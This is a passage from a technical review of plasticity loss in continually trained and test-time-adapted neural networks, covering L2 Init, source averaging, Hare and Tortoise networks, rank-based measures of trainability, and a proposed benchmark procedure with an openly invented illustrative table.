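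TENT and ROID train only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, and freezing the rest of the network may protect them from part of the problem. However, Sun and colleagues froze whole blocks and trained every weight in the last block, so their result doesn't show how long the scales and shifts stay trainable.

Among methods that train on labelled data, the closest to source averaging is Kumar's L2 Init, which adds the penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the network's random starting weights. When the loss no longer depends on a weight, the penalty moves that weight back towards its starting value, where it may be useful for a later task. In five series of image tasks, L2 Init preserved plasticity more consistently than the alternatives. A penalty that pulls weights towards zero instead worked on two of the series but did poorly on the other three.

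Kumar and colleagues also tried drawing new random weights as the anchor at every step, which worked much worse than keeping the original ones. They contrast their penalty, which preserves the ability to learn, with *elastic weight consolidation*, on which EATA's penalty is modelled. Elastic weight consolidation preserves what a network knows by pulling it towards the weights it had after earlier tasks. In test-time adaptation, the source weights are both the result of the original training and the starting point for adaptation, so pulling the network towards them might preserve both its knowledge and its ability to learn.

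*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) supports the general idea. It added the same penalty to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 in two stages. The penalty sped up training more for this network than for one trained from scratch, and it worked better than a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.

The result may still not apply to source averaging, because random and trained anchors differ. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that initial weights contain no knowledge of the problem. Source weights do contain such knowledge, so returning to them does much less harm, but a trained network may also be less plastic than a randomly initialised one.

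The strength of the pull also differs. The strongest penalty in Kumar's main tests had λ = 0.01. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, it would remove 0.02% of the displacement per update, compared with 1% for source averaging at α = 0.99. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) tested a much stronger pull, using the source-averaging formula with the initial weights making up 20% to 80% of the average.

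### Larger networks and gradual change

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured trainability directly. They trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded it. Vietnamese never appeared in the main training, so the test language was unfamiliar to the model each time.

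All the models, which had from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the embedding table), eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest slowed right after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. Larger models began to slow later, but the delay grew less than in proportion to their size. Before the decline, the larger models improved at the test, by more than 1.5% in the largest, because the other languages helped with Vietnamese. A short run could therefore have shown rising adaptability in a model that would later lose it.

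The models also lost plasticity when all the languages were mixed throughout training, so abrupt changes are not necessary for the effect. Weight decay, which weakly pulled every model's weights towards zero, did not prevent the effect.

One cycle took about 76,000 updates, which is comparable with the 117,000 batches of a CCC stream. But the language models trained all their weights from scratch, so these figures can't be used to predict when an adapting image classifier would decline. The method of testing a copy on something the main run never includes does apply to such classifiers.

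Abrupt changes between tasks can still worsen plasticity loss. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) compared sudden task switches with gradual ones. They made the switches gradual by blending the images or labels of neighbouring tasks, or by slowly raising the share of examples from the next task. This substantially reduced plasticity loss across four image and text benchmarks. They argue that a small change in the task moves the minimum of the loss function only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it, while a sudden change can leave the network in a poor region of a new loss landscape.

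Liu and Mou's proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the minimum and that this minimum is worth following. Entropy also has minima where the network predicts the same class for every input, and TENT's collapse on CCC's smooth streams showed that gradual change does not protect against them. Liu and Mou's finding suggests that ImageNet-C's abrupt corruption sequences may exaggerate ordinary plasticity loss, but it gives little reason to expect that gradual change prevents errors from accumulating.

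### Hare and Tortoise networks

A network can keep fitting new data but become worse at generalising from it. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, trained networks on part of a dataset with some labels replaced at random, then on the whole dataset with correct labels. These networks ended with nearly perfect accuracy on the training images, as did networks trained from scratch, but they were less accurate than those networks on test images. Their test accuracy fell further when the first dataset was smaller or its labels were noisier.

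In the harshest setting, the first stage used 10% of the data, and half of those labels were random. Four methods for preserving trainability, including L2 Init, made the training loss fall faster in the second stage, but none improved test accuracy. Moving all the weights 80% of the way back to their initial values improved test accuracy on every dataset. A gentle pull toward the initial weights may therefore preserve the ability to fit new labels without undoing the effects of noisy ones.

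Lee and colleagues wanted a milder remedy that would keep more of what the network had learned. Their method has two networks, the Hare (weights θ_h) and the Tortoise (weights θ_t):

1. The Hare takes an ordinary gradient step on labelled data.
2. The Tortoise follows it as a moving average: θ_t ← μθ_t + (1 − μ)θ_h, with μ = 0.999.
3. Every ten passes through the data, the Hare returns to the Tortoise's weights: θ_h ← θ_t.

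The Tortoise makes the final predictions. It has the same update rule as an EMA teacher, but it does not supply the Hare's training targets.

The resets slow the Hare's drift without stopping it. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 256, ten passes take about 1,950 updates. If the Hare moves steadily in one direction during those updates, the Tortoise covers 56% of that distance, so each reset undoes 44% of the Hare's movement. The next round starts from the reset position, so the total distance has no fixed limit.

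The method beat a plain moving average in the two-stage tests. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it even beat networks that started fresh. On Tiny ImageNet, where the first stage did the most damage, moving the weights most of the way back to their initial values worked better.

The noisy first stage resembles training on pseudo-labels, so the warning about generalisation is relevant to test-time adaptation. The remedy is less likely to work there, because without labels the Tortoise would absorb the Hare's mistakes, as an EMA teacher does, and a reset would not remove mistakes both networks shared. The damage may also differ in size, since all of these networks' weights were trained from scratch over many passes through the data.

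### Why rank cannot replace a test of trainability

The effective rank of a network's features is a popular candidate for a label-free measure of the ability to adapt, but Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues proved that it can be almost perfect in a network that cannot learn at all.

Take a network with one hidden layer, 100 possible inputs and output weights of zero. Each of the first 98 inputs activates a different hidden unit, while the last two activate none. The effective rank of the features is 98 out of a possible 100. Suppose the correct output is 1 for input 99, −1 for input 100 and 0 for all the others. The network already gives the right answer for the first 98 inputs, so they produce no gradient. The last two produce no gradient either, because they activate no hidden units and the output weights are zero. Gradient descent therefore never changes the network, whatever the learning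 rate. By contrast, a sufficiently wide random network can learn almost the whole task in one step.

The rank of the neural tangent kernel, which describes how changes to the weights affect the outputs, also fails as a measure of trainability in the same example. These measures use only the inputs, while trainability also depends on the labels. The proof doesn't show that low rank is harmless, so the sharp falls in rank that Sójka and colleagues saw during several collapses could still be a useful warning. But a steady rank doesn't prove that a network can learn. Lee and colleagues also found that test accuracy had no consistent relation to feature rank, weight size or the share of active units.

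Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues instead propose a measure called optimization readiness, which combines the strength of the gradient on labelled data with its consistency across examples. Even with 1% of the validation data, it predicted which saved versions of a network would learn a task best more reliably than label-free measures did. A deployed network lacks even that much labelled data, but researchers running a benchmark have it.

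### A test that releases the anchor

A benchmark could separate the explanations for a flat curve by copying the network at intervals, say every 10,000 batches, and testing the copies while the original continues undisturbed:

1. Choose a labelled domain that the stream never contains, and divide it into training and test images.
2. Copy the adapted network and turn off its averaging, penalties and resets. Make a fresh copy of the source network as well.
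3. Measure both copies on the test images. Then train the same parameters in both on the same labelled batches, with new optimiser states and the same number of updates.
4. Measure both again, compare their gains and final accuracies, and discard them.
5. Take another copy of the adapted network, turn off its anchor too, and let it continue on the unlabelled stream. Discard it after a few thousand batches.

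The baseline should be a source network with frozen weights and recomputed normalisation statistics. Its accuracy on the stream shows how much of the gain comes from the statistics alone, and its accuracy on the held-out domain is the fresh copy's accuracy before training. If the network has no batch normalisation, the baseline is the plain source network.

The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented to illustrate the test. A, B, C and D are four possible adapted networks, all with flat accuracy curves.

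| Network | Stream, anchor on | Stream, anchor released | Held-out domain, before | Held-out domain, after | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source, recomputed statistics | 31 | – | 30 | – | – |
| Fresh source copy | – | – | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| A | 42 | 43 | 34 | 51 | 17 |
| B | 32 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 42 | 9 | 33 | 50 | 17 |
| D | 42 | 42 | 33 | 40 | 7 |

Network A has adapted successfully. It gains less from the labels than the fresh copy, but only because it starts higher, and it finishes slightly ahead. Network B has barely changed from its source. It can still learn, and its stream accuracy rises once the anchor no longer constrains it. Network C depends on the averaging to undo harmful updates and collapses without it, although its weights learn well from correct labels. Network D has lost trainability, since it finishes ten points behind the fresh copy after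 the same training. Stream accuracy alone can't distinguish A, C and D.

The test images must be separate from the labelled training images, because the networks of Lee and colleagues could fit new data perfectly and still generalise badly. A single learning rate may favour the source copy, so the comparison should include several. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone, so a ten-point gap would be clear but a one-point gap would need repeated runs.

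To find out how averaging itself affects trainability, researchers would have to run the whole stream with several values of α, including 1, while keeping the loss and everything else the same. They should also run it without averaging at a lower learning rate, because smaller updates can also keep a network near its source.
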